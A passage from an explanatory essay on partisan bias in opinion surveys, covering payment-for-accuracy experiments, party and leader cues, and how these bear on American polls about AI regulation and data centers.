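If the payments did reduce partisan answering, it may be because people stood to earn less if they misreported their beliefs. The payments may also have made people think harder before answering, so that they were less likely to infer whatever answer suited their party.

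Graham looked for evidence by comparing the treatments' effects on different groups. Both explanations imply larger effects among strong partisans, who have more reason to defend their side, and among educated people, who know better which answers would help it. But the gap shrank by about a fifth among both strong partisans and people who only lean toward a party, and education made no clear difference.

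Prior and colleagues found a related pattern in 2008 when they measured general political knowledge with a quiz. Without incentives, the gap was widest among knowledgeable people, and incentives reduced it to about the level seen among the least knowledgeable. A quiz may be better than years of schooling for measuring whether people know which answers suit their party, but this result comes from a single survey.

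Peterson and Iyengar tested the reasoning explanation more directly by letting people consult news sources before they answered. If payment made people reason more fairly, they should have chosen sources from their own side less often, but they chose the same kinds of sources with or without payment. Graham takes this as a sign that payment reduced misreporting instead of improving reasoning. But about two-thirds of the gap remained with payment. People still relied on partisan sources when they were paid for accuracy, and they probably believed what they found there.

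Kabir Khanna and Gaurav Sood showed people numbers on whether a policy had worked and asked them to interpret the numbers. When the correct answer contradicted people's views, paying for correct answers raised the share who gave it by 4.6 percentage points on average, though the increase was clear in only three of six comparisons. People who acknowledged that the evidence went against their views often dismissed it as not credible. Khanna and Sood interpreted this as the bias that payment had removed from one answer returning in the next.

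The 2019 review *Partisan Bias in Surveys*, by John Bullock and Gabriel Lenz, concluded that partisan differences often don't come from sincere, considered beliefs, but that their cause is hard to determine. That still seems right. The photographs and the Florida voting records show that some people misreport, but no study has established how much of a typical partisan gap comes from misreporting. According to Poliscidata, a political science website, Graham wants more experiments that isolate why people give partisan answers.

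### The economy after the 2024 election

Trump's return to office gave researchers an unusually good opportunity to test whether people's survey answers reflect their real opinions. In November 2024, Democrats rated the economy much more highly than Republicans did, and by April 2025 the reverse was true. The switch might seem too convenient to be sincere.

*Expressive responding not to blame for partisan economic views after Trump win* (Dolan, 2025) describes an experiment in which Graham tested this assumption. In April and May 2025, Graham asked more than 2,800 adults recruited through Prolific to predict economic growth, unemployment and inflation figures that the government had not yet published, so nobody could look up the answers. Some participants could earn $2 for a correct forecast.

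Republicans were more positive than Democrats by 0.44 standard deviations without payment and by 0.38 with it, a change that was not statistically significant. The payment did motivate people, since those offered it spent longer on the questions and more often left the survey page to look for information. But the reasoning they wrote down was no more balanced than that of people who weren't offered payment. Graham concluded that the gap was mostly genuine.

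The experiment can't rule out a modest amount of expressive responding, as Graham acknowledges. With about 2,500 people divided by party and payment, chance alone could easily shift the result by 0.1 standard deviations. A true reduction of a quarter, the average in his reanalysis, would be 0.11 standard deviations, only 0.05 more than he observed. His result is better evidence against a reduction of half or more, like those in the first experiments.

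Rholes and Wabitsch (2026), in *When Talk Isn’t Cheap*, reached almost the opposite conclusion from a similar experiment. They also recruited people through Prolific, 1,000 in September 2024 and 1,017 in March 2025, and asked them to forecast inflation over the next year. Some would receive up to $10 a year later, depending on their accuracy, and others a fixed $4. Among people with no incentive to be accurate, the average Democratic forecast rose from 1.7% before the election to 11.6% after it, while the average Republican forecast fell from 6.0% to −2.1% (falling prices). Incentives reduced the difference between the parties' forecasts by about 70%, and Rholes and Wabitsch attribute most of the original difference to cheap talk.

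The size of the payment may explain part of the difference from Graham's study, although earlier experiments found no convincing evidence that larger payments work better. The choice of question probably matters more. An open question about next year's inflation tends to draw extreme answers, and someone who wants to condemn the president can do so by answering 30%. Such answers would probably be among the first to disappear when people are paid for accuracy. Graham's respondents predicted official figures that were due out soon, and he found that guesses about inflation were less stable over time than guesses about growth.

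A 70% reduction also doesn't prove that the unpaid forecasts were insincere. The payments also brought people's forecasts closer to those of professionals. People may have stopped giving insincere answers, but they may also have thought more carefully or checked what experts expected. Together, the two studies suggest that pollsters should be more suspicious of extreme numerical answers than of a general tendency to see the economy as better or worse.

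### Which answer predicts what people do

Prior and colleagues thought their results were bad news for surveys but good news for democracy, because if voters know more than they admit, they can still use that knowledge when they vote. Malka and Adelman doubt that voters will. They argue that the loyalty that leads someone to give a false answer in a survey also affects her vote, and that she will find another justification if she has to give up the first. They cite experiments by Martin Bisgaard in which partisans accepted economic news that was bad for their side and then decided that the president had little control over the economy.

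In Bullock and colleagues' 2008 experiment, unpaid respondents whose factual answers were one standard deviation closer to the Democratic end were 22 percentage points more likely to support Obama. The difference was only 13 points among respondents who had a chance to win a prize for accurate answers. Bullock and colleagues conclude that partisan cheering makes factual beliefs look more important to voters than they are. Malka and Adelman reply that the unpaid answers are a better guide to the loyalties that decide votes.

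These conclusions are compatible because they concern different uses of a survey. Someone who wants to know how many Republicans believe that Trump's crowd was larger should not count people who know it wasn't, even if they will vote exactly like believers. But the partisan answers may be better for predicting votes.

An experiment by Andrea Robbett and Peter Hans Matthews gives some support to the view that elections encourage cheering. Some respondents earned money if their own answer to a political question was right, while others voted in a group and earned money only if the majority was right. The partisan gap was about 5 points among the individuals and 13 points among the voters. Bullock and colleagues' model would predict this difference. A single vote seldom decides the group's answer, so voters give up little expected money by cheering. A single vote is even less likely to decide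 a national election.

All this evidence concerns facts and forecasts. Bullock and colleagues suggested that people who misstate facts to support their party might misstate their attitudes for the same reason, but they didn't test this. Malka and Adelman found no convincing evidence that people do so on prominent political issues. But Graham's review includes one suggestive result, from a list experiment in which conservatives were more likely to endorse progressive taxation than when asked directly.

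## What the payment experiments imply for questions about AI

No published experiment appears to have paid people for accurate answers about AI or data centers to see whether Democrats and Republicans would then agree more. A three-country study of AI petitions paid for correct answers to knowledge questions, but its purpose was to measure what people knew. Two experiments registered in 2026 probably won't settle the matter, because neither public registry entry mentions payment for accuracy. Bottan and Preuss (2026), in *AI Beliefs and Policy Preferences*, planned to show 1,500 people videos about technology and jobs before asking about AI regulation. Wang (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Political Polarization*, planned to have 600 to 800 people think about their economic or cultural identity before dividing $100 among four organizations. Any estimate of how much partisan cheerleading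 AI polls contain therefore relies on analogy with questions about other subjects, such as unemployment and inflation.

The analogy may overstate the effect of payment. In *Partisan belief in new misinformation is resistant to accuracy incentives*, Stein, Keuschnigg and van de Rijt (2024) point out that earlier experiments used published statistics and debunked headlines. They expected people to be more sincere about unfamiliar claims, and found that payment did little to reduce partisan belief in them. Many claims about data centers are unfamiliar, since about a quarter of the people in POLITICO's poll could not correctly say what a data center was. If payment did not change their answers, that would suggest their guesses were sincere, though the guesses could still be inaccurate.

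### Which poll questions payment could test

Recent polls include questions of every kind. Axios' *Electricity rates aren't top concern about data centers, poll shows* (2026) reports a question about electricity prices, and the Rainey Center asked voters about data centers' water use. Verasight's *74% of Americans expect the AI boom to continue* describes a forecast for 2026, and Cobb County Courier's *Poll finds bipartisan agreement on a key issue* reports results on AI's threat to humanity. The Annenberg Public Policy Center asked about regulation and AI's impact over ten years.

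| Subject | Result | Could payment test it? |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of a data center on local electricity prices (Axios) | About two-thirds expected a rise | Yes, if reworded to ask for a published figure |
| Data centers' water use (Rainey Center) | 55% had negative or uncertain beliefs | Yes, if reworded to ask for a recorded amount |
| Whether the AI boom will continue or crash in 2026 (Verasight) | Continue: 74%; crash: 15% | Yes, once the year is over, if the question defines a crash |
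| AI's impact on the US over ten years (Annenberg) | Negative: 39%; positive: 18% | Not as worded |
| Whether AI will threaten humanity's future (Cobb County Courier) | Agree: 60% of Democrats, 53% of Republicans | Not by waiting for the outcome |
| Whether government has done too little to regulate AI (Annenberg) | Too little: 68% | No, because it asks for a preference |

Even the factual questions need new wording before researchers can pay for correct answers. People who expected electricity prices to rise could answer "a lot" or "somewhat", but "somewhat" is too vague to mark as right or wrong. A researcher could instead ask for the average price of electricity in the respondent's state last year and pay for answers close to the official figure. But that question doesn't mention data centers, and estimates of how much of a price increase they caused conflict, with no official figure to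 settle the matter.

The researcher could instead pay people to say what a particular study found. But as with the official unemployment rate, someone who distrusted the study could collect the money by repeating its finding.

Water use is easier to test, because a utility can measure how much a given data center takes. The Rainey Center's 55% combines voters who thought badly of data centers' water use with voters who were unsure about it. Paying respondents a small amount for answering "don't know", as Bullock and colleagues did, would help separate the two groups.

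Data centers are a promising subject for such an experiment because the parties already disagree about their effects. In January 2026, the Pew Research Center found that Democrats were more likely than Republicans to say data centers were mostly bad in several respects. If payment brought the parties' estimates of water use and prices closer together, some of that disagreement would probably be expressive responding. This would not show that Democrats secretly welcomed data centers. *Expressive Survey Responding* argues that people often use factual claims to justify loyalties they would keep anyway.

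### Paying for forecasts

Researchers can pay people for correct forecasts once the outcome is known. Graham and Yair (2022), in *Expressive Responding and Trump's Big Lie*, used this method to study the claim that fraud had decided the 2020 presidential election. They let people bet on two prominent predictions that had grown out of the claim. People who endorsed the claim only to show support for Trump should have been reluctant to lose money on those predictions. The bets, along with a list experiment and requests for honesty, produced little evidence of such expressive responding. Nearly everyone who endorsed the claim seemed to believe it, though only about half of them were confident.

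The inflation experiment by Rholes and Wabitsch is the closest parallel to asking partisans for forecasts about AI. Paying for accuracy removed about 70% of the difference between the parties' forecasts. The accuracy bonuses and the fixed fee were both due a year later, and the researchers used past forecasting errors to set the amounts so that differences in average earnings would not explain the results.

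The experiment also included a group who would be paid only for a second forecast, made after reading projections from the Federal Reserve. Their first forecasts resembled those of people on the fixed fee. Apparently, people changed an answer when money depended on it, and the prospect of a bonus elsewhere in the survey made little difference.

Payment had its largest effect on Republicans in 2024 and Democrats in 2025, in each case supporters of the party that did not hold the presidency. Among Democrats interviewed both times, those paid for accuracy revised their forecasts by about seven percentage points less than those paid a fixed fee. If answers about AI followed the same pattern, paying for accuracy under President Trump would change Democrats' answers more than Republicans'.

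Verasight's question about the AI boom could work in much the same way because it names a year, but it would first need to define a crash. If technology shares fell by a third while companies kept building data centers, people who had predicted opposite outcomes could both claim to be right.

Ten-year forecasts are also harder to reward because people care less about distant payments. Rholes and Wabitsch assumed that people value money due in a year at 80% of the same amount today. At that rate, $10 is worth $8 today if it arrives in one year, but only about $1.07 if it arrives in ten (10 × 0.8¹⁰). Researchers would have to promise about $75 in ten years to equal $10 in one, and respondents would have to trust them to pay.

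A question that lets researchers pay for correct answers may also measure something different from the opinion the pollster was interested in. In Graham's 2025 experiment, Dolan reports, people's answers about how the economy was doing were steadier over time than their guesses about economic statistics. Guesses about growth reflected those general views better than guesses about inflation or unemployment did. A researcher who wanted to test whether people were sincere about AI's impact on the country could pay for accurate forecasts of next year's unemployment rate, but someone who expects AI to do great harm might expect that harm to take another form or come later.

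### Forecasts about human extinction

Nobody could collect on a bet that AI would destroy humanity. Suppose a survey promised to pay respondents in 2050 for accurate forecasts. A respondent who thinks extinction has a 20% chance would be paid only if humanity survived. A forecast of 0% would then earn the most, so the payment would encourage her to give a lower probability than she believes.

Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, proposed dividing forecasters into two groups, asking each person to predict the other group's median forecast, and giving larger prizes to those who come closer. A forecaster who believes the other group is well informed and trying to be accurate should predict that its median will match her own best guess about the truth.

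The method can fail if people settle for an easy answer. In an example by Karger and colleagues, three people forecast deaths from pandemics over the next century and win a prize if they all agree. They could do serious research and agree on a figure, but they could also win by all saying zero. The proposed remedy is to include at least one person whom the others know will do the research, so that they have to do it too to match that person's answer.

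In June 2021, the researchers tested the method on 1,284 people recruited through Prolific, who forecast short-term outcomes such as COVID-19 cases, the weather and oil prices. Some could win $100 for forecasts that were among the closest to what happened. Others could win it for coming closest to the forecasts of superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments. The rest were entered in a random draw for $100 prizes. People who tried to match the superforecasters were about as accurate as those rewarded for matching events, though slightly less so on a measure that also took into account how uncertain they were. Both groups were more accurate than the people in the random draw.

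That result is encouraging, but it comes from questions whose answers were known within a month. No one can check whether the method works as well for questions about extinction. The method also gives people a reason to hide their own view when they think others are biased. If the woman expects superforecasters to be complacent about AI, she should answer 1% even though she believes 20%. Karger and colleagues acknowledge this problem and rely on forecasters with strong records to limit it. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock likewise recommend the method for top forecasters.

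Paying people to predict experts' answers about AI risk would be a poor test of partisan cheerleading. Democrats and Republicans might make similar predictions because they had the same impression of the experts, while still disagreeing about the danger as much as before.

Even specialists have confused a predicted share of votes with a probability. *Introducing LEAP*, a post by the Forecasting Research Institute, describes a survey that asked AI experts what share of the panel would say, at the end of 2030, that the world most resembled a scenario of rapid AI progress. Their average answer was 23%. The institute first reported this as a 23% chance of rapid progress, and changed its wording after readers pointed out the difference. An expert could be almost certain that 23% of the panel would choose the scenario while thinking the scenario had a very different chance of coming true.

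### What a smaller partisan gap would change

Researchers can't pay people for correct answers about whether government has done too little to regulate AI, because the question asks for an opinion, but the earlier experiments help illustrate how partisan cheerleading might affect the result. In Annenberg's summer survey, 80% of Democrats and 58% of Republicans said "too little", a gap of 22 points. Across the 44 studies in Graham's reanalysis, treatments removed about a quarter of the gap on average, which here would be 5.5 points. If half of that came from each party, the share saying "too little" would fall by 2.75 points among Democrats and rise by the same amount among Republicans.

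| Assumption | Democrats saying "too little" | Republicans saying "too little" |
|---|---|---|
| Answers as given | 80% | 58% |
| Gap shrinks by a quarter, equally from both sides | About 77% | About 61% |
| Gap shrinks by a quarter, all from Democrats | 74.5% | 58% |
| Gap disappears, all from Democrats | 58% | 58% |

Both majorities remain in every row. The third row may be more realistic than the second if the party out of power does most of the exaggerating, as it did in the inflation experiment. If Democrats were 40% of the population, the 5.5-point fall among them would lower the overall figure by about two points.

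These figures are illustrative and should not replace the published ones. The quarter comes almost entirely from factual questions, and nobody has shown that partisans exaggerate their policy preferences by the same amount. The calculation also assumes that loyalty to Trump leads Republicans to understate their desire for regulation. If some Republicans overstated it, perhaps because they associate technology companies with liberals, a correction could lower their figure as well. The survey also had a margin of sampling error of 3.5 points for the full sample and more for each party.

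### Biases that both parties share

Experiments that measure the partisan gap detect only distortions that push Democrats and Republicans apart. People in both parties may say "too little" because they are angry at technology companies, or because they approve of anything that sounds like safety. That would raise the overall share giving that answer without widening the gap.

Suppose, as an invented example, that 15 of every 100 Democrats, Republicans and independents chose "too little" only to express anger at technology companies. If they had answered sincerely instead, the Democratic figure would be 65% and the Republican figure 43%. The gap would still be 22 points, but the overall figure would fall from 68% to 53%, and the senator could no longer say that most Republicans wanted more regulation. A shared bias of that size would matter far more to the senator than the partisan exaggeration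 in the table.

The inflation experiment is a real example of payment moving both parties' answers in the same direction. Rholes and Wabitsch found that before the 2024 election, after limiting extreme answers, forecasts averaged 2.1% among Democrats and 7.3% among Republicans when respondents weren't paid for accuracy, and 0.2% and 2.4% when they were. The difference between the parties shrank by 2.9 points, but the midpoint between them fell more, from 4.7% to 1.3%. Independents' average also fell, from 8.4% to 3.4%. The typical forecast in each group changed much less, so payment seems mainly to have discouraged extreme answers, including many that had little to do with party.

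Researchers could see that change because they compared the average answers of people with and without payment. They could do the same with factual questions about data centers. If payment lowered both parties' estimates of water use equally, a study that reported only the gap between the parties would miss the change, but the averages would show it. Researchers can't make this comparison for preferences about regulation.

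Biases that both parties share may matter most where the parties already agree. In the poll reported by the Cobb County Courier, 60% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans said AI would threaten humanity's future. Removing a quarter of that seven-point gap would change each party's figure by less than one point. But agreement bias of the size YouGov found in Britain, five to seven points, could by itself have pushed the Republican figure above 50%.

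A survey could test whether anger at technology companies affects answers about regulation by letting a random half of respondents rate the companies first. If fewer people in that half said there was "too little" regulation, some of the others were probably using the regulation question to criticize the companies. If both halves answered alike, the result would be harder to interpret, because rating the companies might also remind people of reasons to regulate them. An angry answer may still be sincere, since distrust of a company is often a sensible reason to want rules for it.

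## Experiments that attach a politician or party to a policy

In the simplest test of whether endorsements change opinions about AI regulation, researchers describe the same policy to everyone and tell a randomly chosen half that a particular party or politician supports it. Because the split is random, the two halves should otherwise have similar opinions. If their answers differ by more than chance would produce, researchers can attribute the difference to the endorsement, which is called an elite cue.

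Suppose a pollster describes the senator's testing bill to equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans. Without a name attached, 70% of Democrats and 60% of Republicans support it. When the description adds that President Trump backs the bill, Democratic support falls to 55% and Republican support rises to 75%. Overall support is 65% both times, even though the name shifted each party by 15 points and reversed the partisan gap. Researchers therefore usually analyze the effects of cues separately for each party.

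### How much a name can change

In one of the best-known experiments on party cues, described in *Party Over Policy* (2003), Cohen gave college students a made-up newspaper report about a state welfare plan. One version was more generous than any real American program, paying almost $800 a month to a family with one child, with full medical insurance and two years of college tuition, for up to eight years. The other was harsher than any real program, paying $250 a month for at most a year and a half. The report also said either that 95% of House Democrats and 10% of House Republicans supported the plan, or the reverse. Students then rated the plan from 1 (extremely opposed) to 7 (extremely in favor).

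| Students | Average rating if own party supported the plan | Average rating if own party opposed it |
|---|---|---|
| Liberals | 5.46 | 3.15 |
| Conservatives | 5.49 | 2.69 |

Liberal students supported even the harsh plan when Democrats backed it, and conservative students supported even the lavish one when Republicans backed it. Yet the students said the details of the plan and their own philosophy of government had influenced them most. They rated the influence of both between 5.7 and 5.9 on a seven-point scale, and that of the typical Democrat's or Republican's beliefs at 3.25.

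The experiment probably understates how much content matters to the wider public. Cohen analyzed the answers of 72 students he had chosen for their strong partisan and ideological views. A sample that small could easily miss a moderate effect of content. The party cue also came with arguments. The report quoted a Democrat who said the plan would "lighten the financial burden of the poor" when the party supported it, and one who called it "only a band-aid effort" when the party opposed it. Some students may have found these remarks persuasive.

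The plan's content affected students' ratings in one way Cohen had not predicted. When Republicans supported the plan, both groups of students rated the generous version higher than the harsh one (4.94 versus 3.70). When Democrats supported it, the harsh version rated slightly higher, but that difference could be due to chance. People may trust an endorsement more when it goes against what they expect from the party.

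Cohen expected party cues to have the most influence when a policy's merits are open to interpretation and the party seems relevant to the subject. By that reasoning, cues should change few minds about abortion, where most people already know what is at stake for them. AI regulation is much more open to interpretation, and party cues should become more relevant as politicians take sides on it.

It is usually hard to tell whether partisans follow their leaders or just agree with them. A Republican who shares Trump's view on taxes may be loyal to Trump or just conservative. In *Does Party Trump Ideology?*, Barber and Pope (2018) could separate the two because Trump had made both liberal and conservative statements on many issues. They showed people either a liberal or a conservative statement he had actually made. Someone guided by conservative principles should have accepted the conservative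 positions and rejected the liberal ones.

Many people accepted both. Those most likely to follow Trump in either direction were strong Republicans, people who approved of him, self-described conservatives and people who knew little about politics. BYU News' *Does political party trump ideology?*, an account from the researchers' university, describes people's policy positions as "quite malleable" when they hear their party's leaders disagree. Barber and Pope conclude more narrowly that the United States has a large number of party loyalists, which leaves room for many others who hold to their views.

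Naming a politician or party can reduce support for a policy as well as raise it. Ma and Miles (2025) varied the parties' positions on a hypothetical free trade agreement in two experiments. Support was significantly lower among people who read that their own party opposed the agreement or that the other party supported it. Those people were also more likely to look for further information. A question about AI that names Trump gives Democrats the same kind of cue.

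Experiments outside the United States, in Great Britain, Hungary and Poland, also found that party cues influenced partisans' policy preferences. The effect may have been stronger where the party system was better established.

### Adding details and arguments

Participants in many cue experiments learn very little about the policy, so they have almost nothing except the party's position on which to base an opinion. In a 2009 study, the political scientist Adam Berinsky asked 4,019 American adults about a military intervention in South Korea, giving them one to three sentences about its purpose and likely casualties. Support was 12% to 22% higher when both parties favored the intervention than when both opposed it. Changing the purpose and the casualties changed support by only 5% to 12%.

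In two experiments John Bullock published in 2011, people read fuller descriptions of policies. Their opinions depended at least as much on the descriptions as on the parties' positions. Learning the parties' positions did not seem to make them think less about the policies. Bullock cautioned that people rarely come across even modest descriptions of policies in ordinary life.

A newer study by Ryan McKay and a colleague at Royal Holloway, University of London, supports the same conclusion. According to the NOMIS Foundation's *Policy over party* (2026), people who received clear information about a policy were less likely to let party cues decide their opinion. Encouraging them to think harder about politics had no measurable effect. This suggests that people follow cues partly because they lack information, not only because they are lazy. Most poll questions about AI are a sentence or two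 long and give little information about the policy, so a politician's name in one could have close to its full effect.

Arguments can persuade people even when their party's leader takes the other side. In 2023, Ben Tappin, Adam Berinsky and David Rand reported an experiment with 4,531 American partisans, 24 policy issues and 48 persuasive messages. Some people read only a message, some learned only that their party's leader (Trump or Joe Biden) took the opposite position on the issue, and some got both. The leaders' positions often had a larger effect than the messages, but the messages persuaded people about as much when their leader disagreed as when the researchers did not mention the leader.

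Suppose an argument for the senator's bill raises Republican support by 5 points, and news that Trump opposes the bill lowers it by 10. If the two effects add up, as they roughly did in the experiment, Republicans who hear both will be 5 points less supportive than those who hear neither. The argument would still help the senator, though not enough to offset Trump's opposition. If party loyalty made people ignore the other side's arguments, the argument would have no effect and support would fall by the full 10 points.

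### When real leaders take a position

Participants in these experiments read a politician's or party's position just before they answer. In everyday life, they may never hear what their leaders think, or may hear it alongside objections from the other party. Some researchers have therefore followed the same voters over time as real politicians took new positions.

In his 2012 book *Follow the Leader?*, Gabriel Lenz used panel studies to test whether voters choose candidates for their policies or adopt the policies of candidates they already support. One case was the 2000 presidential campaign, when George W. Bush proposed letting people invest some of their Social Security taxes in the stock market and Al Gore opposed it. Lenz found little sign that Bush supporters who disliked the idea moved toward Gore once they learned where the candidates stood. Voters who learned the candidates' positions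 were more likely to keep their candidate and adopt his policy than to switch.

The main strength of this evidence is that Lenz knew what people thought before the campaign made the issue prominent, so he could tell whether their vote or their opinion had changed. But he could not randomly assign who learned the candidates' positions. People who pay attention to a campaign also hear the candidates' arguments, so some may have adopted Bush's position because he persuaded them.

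In Denmark, parties abruptly reversed their positions on two major welfare issues, unemployment benefits and early retirement. Rune Slothuus and Martin Bisgaard had surveyed the same Danes five times around these reversals. In a 2021 study, they reported that voters' opinions changed immediately and substantially when their own party changed its position, even among people who had previously held the opposite view. This test is cleaner than many of Lenz's American cases because voters for other parties, who were exposed to the same news, serve as a comparison group.

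Nemčok, Wass and Vesa, in *Partisan Influence on Policy Preferences in Retrenching the Welfare State*, found a similar pattern in Finland, where voters' preferences shifted in response to welfare reforms that their own parties had started. Welfare is a hard test of party influence because voters are familiar with the benefits and can lose money if their party's reforms pass. If voters follow their party on welfare, they may follow it at least as readily on AI regulation, which few of them have had to think about for long.

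### Trump's name in a question about data centers

In POLITICO's January 2026 poll, adults said whether they supported a plan to build more data centers in the United States. A separate question was about a push by Trump to develop AI models by building data centers across the country. Plautz and Marshall report that support for Trump's push was much lower.

| Group | Support a plan to build more data centers | Support a push by Trump to develop AI by building them |
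|---|---|---|
| Kamala Harris's 2024 voters | 49% | 28% |
| Voters undecided about the midterms | 36% | 15% |
| Men | 58% | 46% |
| Women | 41% | 26% |

These figures don't show how much of the drop was due to Trump, because the second question added both his name and AI, and either could have reduced support. Barry Rabe, a public policy scholar at the University of Michigan, told Plautz and Marshall that both labels had negative political associations, but he thought Trump's name was especially damaging among Democrats and undecided voters.

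The drop was too large to have come from Harris voters alone. Support fell by 12 points among men and 15 among women, or 13 to 14 points overall. If Harris voters were about a third of the sample, their 21-point drop accounts for roughly 7 of those points. The rest must have come from Trump voters and people who voted for neither candidate. The mention of AI may therefore have put people off too, as the National Security Institute's later experiment would suggest, though Trump is also unpopular with many nonvoters.

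Plautz and Marshall also don't say that POLITICO put the two questions to separate, randomly chosen groups. If the same people answered both, some may have used the second to say what they thought of Trump, having already given their view of data centers. The result would then be a comparison of two questions rather than an experiment. A proper test would randomly assign people to four groups, with one reading the plain question, one a version that mentions AI, one a version that mentions Trump, and one a version that mentions both. Comparing the groups would show how much each addition lowered support, and whether the two together lowered it by more than the sum of their separate effects.

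The same poll weakly suggests that Trump's supporters follow him on data centers. *Data centers are a growing political issue* (2026) reports that 55% of Trump voters who called themselves MAGA Republicans (after his slogan, "Make America Great Again") supported a new data center in their area, compared with 38% of his other voters and 36% of Harris voters. Party therefore made almost no difference except among Trump's most committed supporters, which is what we would expect if they were following him rather than his party.

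But the 17-point difference does not come from random assignment. MAGA Republicans may differ from Trump's other voters in age, sex, where they live or how much they like large construction projects, and any of these could explain it. Later surveys of MAGA supporters also suggest that Trump's influence is limited. In September, UMass Poll's *Just 1 in 9 Americans Support AI Data Center Construction* (2026) found that 25% of the strongest MAGA supporters favored a data center in their community and 42% opposed one. The next month, 29% of MAGA supporters in a CNBC survey favored one within ten miles of home and 40% opposed it, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Data Center Push Faces Voter Backlash* (2026).

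These polls differed in their wording and in how they defined MAGA supporters, so the fall from 55% may be less steep than it appears. Even so, MAGA supporters were now more likely to oppose a nearby data center than to favor one, although Trump still supported data centers. They were closer to him on AI in general. In the CNBC survey, nearly 55% of them wanted companies to keep developing advanced AI while Congress worked on regulations, and 27% wanted a pause. Perhaps people will follow a leader on distant questions but not on what happens near their homes.

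POLITICO's *Poll* (2026) also reversed the usual design by asking about candidates instead of policies. Among people who read about a Republican candidate who favored a local data center, 41% said this made them less likely to support the candidate, compared with 39% among those who read about a Democrat with the same position. The party label made almost no difference there, but it mattered more when the candidate opposed a data center, with 47% saying they would be more likely to support such a Democrat and only 36% such a Republican. These figures are people's own estimates of how a position would affect their vote, and many would never have considered voting for the other party's candidate anyway.

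If Trump turned against data centers, researchers could carry out an American equivalent of the Danish study. McKenzie Wilson of Blue Rose Research told POLITICO that Democrats should be prepared for him to switch sides on data centers, as she said he often does on unpopular issues. A panel like Annenberg's could then show whether his supporters became more hostile to data centers and Democrats less hostile.

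### Experiments on AI messages

*How Media Coverage and Elite Communication Shape Public Opinion on AI Regulation* (Mitts and Raviv, 2024) describes an experiment that randomly varied both the message Americans read about AI and the source it came from. The messages concerned racial bias in automated decisions, job losses from automation, and the social effects of large language models, the systems behind chatbots. Varying message and source separately would show whether people respond to the argument or to whoever makes it. The abstract describes the design but gives no results.

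*Artificial Intelligence in Election Campaigns* (2024) examined whether partisans would dismiss information about deceptive uses of AI when it reflected badly on their own party. The researchers told randomly chosen groups about such uses by Democratic or Republican candidates, then asked about AI regulation and a temporary ban on powerful AI systems. The experiment is relevant to how a scandal might affect support for AI rules, but it does not test whether people adopt a leader's position on them.

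*Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger experiment that tested the effect of a politician's argument without a party label. In late 2024, 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy took part in a survey. Some read a made-up political statement about AI and automation, and a control group read none. The researchers presented the statements as fictitious so that nobody would mistake them for a real leader's words.

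| Statement | Main claim | Change in share wanting politicians to intervene |
|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | Higher productivity and new jobs | −2.6 points |
| Balanced | Uncertain future, with gains and losses | +4.0 points |
| Pessimistic | Fewer jobs and worse conditions | +6.7 points |

In the control group, 64% wanted politicians to intervene, and even the pessimistic statement raised that share only to about 71%. All three statements, including the optimistic one, slightly increased support for specific regulation, redistribution and education policies, by similar amounts. Just bringing AI to mind may have made people want something done about it, as Zaller's model would suggest.

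Battiston and colleagues also found that the negative statement and the positive ones each had more influence on people who had begun with the opposite view of the technology, which brought people's views closer together. A party label might do the opposite, by making half the audience suspicious of the speaker. Researchers could test this by giving the same three statements to more groups and attributing them to a Democrat or a Republican.

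### Three readings of a cue effect

A Harris voter who supports building more data centers but says no when the question mentions Trump may have inferred something about the plan from his name. If she thinks he favors technology companies, she can reasonably expect his version to have weaker environmental rules. People who trust a politician instead treat the politician's support as evidence that the policy is good. Relying on a trusted source is often sensible because politics is complicated.

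Alternatively, her loyalty may have changed her opinion. She would then dislike the plan because Trump supports it, and would still dislike it if she knew every detail. Her opinion would be sincere, and she would probably hold it the next time she heard about data centers. Loyalty and learning are hard to tell apart, however. Cohen found that a party's position influenced students by changing what they assumed the welfare plan was like and which moral values they saw in it. The students could have been making reasonable inferences, or looking for reasons to agree with their party.

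Her opinion of data centers may also be unchanged, and she may instead be engaging in expressive responding. Bullock and colleagues raised this possibility when they wrote that party cues "may merely remind participants" of the satisfaction they get from partisan answers. In their model, she gets no such satisfaction from a question about data centers that names no politician, because it has no obvious partisan answer. Adding Trump's name lets her cheer for her party by saying no. A stronger desire to cheer would also explain why incentives worked less well in Prior and colleagues' experiment when a question named Bush.

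The senator would have to prepare differently in each case. If people use the sponsor's name to infer what the bill does, a detailed description should win back many of those the name put off. If loyalty changes their opinion, the choice of sponsor could lose support that no description will recover. If they are only expressing their feelings about the sponsor, the bill may look unpopular in polls that mention the sponsor but face little real opposition, although voters who enjoy attacking a politician in a survey may also enjoy doing so at the ballot box.

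Researchers could separate the three by adding further steps to a cue experiment.

| Step | If people learned from the source | If loyalty changed their opinion | If the name prompted expressive answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Describe the policy in full | Cue effect shrinks | Cue effect mostly remains | Cue effect mostly remains |
| Let people rate the politician first | Little change | Little change | Cue effect shrinks |
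| Ask again weeks later without the name | Some of the effect lasts | Some of the effect lasts | Effect disappears |

The existing studies cover parts of this table. Studies by John Bullock and by McKay and his colleague suggest that learning accounts for some of the effect, because people relied less on the parties when they knew more about the policy. Barber and Pope's results are compatible with either loyalty or expressive responding. They are harder to explain as careful learning, because conservatives who accepted Trump's liberal positions would have had to decide that they had been wrong about a range of issues. The Danish and Finnish studies point toward a real change of opinion, because voters were responding to events outside the survey and not just to a name in a question.

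No single step is decisive. People forget most of what they read in surveys, so an effect that disappears after three weeks may have reflected sincere opinions while it lasted. Rating Trump first would let the Harris voter vent, but it could also remind her how much she dislikes him. Researchers could partly address these problems by adding a factual question, such as how much water a typical data center uses, and paying a random half of respondents for accurate answers. If naming Trump raised Democrats' estimates as much among those paid for accuracy as among the rest, his name probably changed what they believed.

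## How climate change and COVID-19 became partisan issues

Short survey experiments can't show what happens when leaders disagree for months or years, so researchers also study issues that have divided the public. Climate change is the best-documented American example. COVID-19 divided Americans much faster, and researchers have good records of how people acted on their opinions.

### Climate change from 1989 to 2026

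*The great divide* (Carmichael, Brulle and Huxster, 2017) reports that 67% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans worried a great deal or a fair amount about global warming when Gallup asked in 1989. The partisan gap had grown to 27 points by 2001 and 44 points by 2016, when 84% of Democrats and 40% of Republicans were worried.

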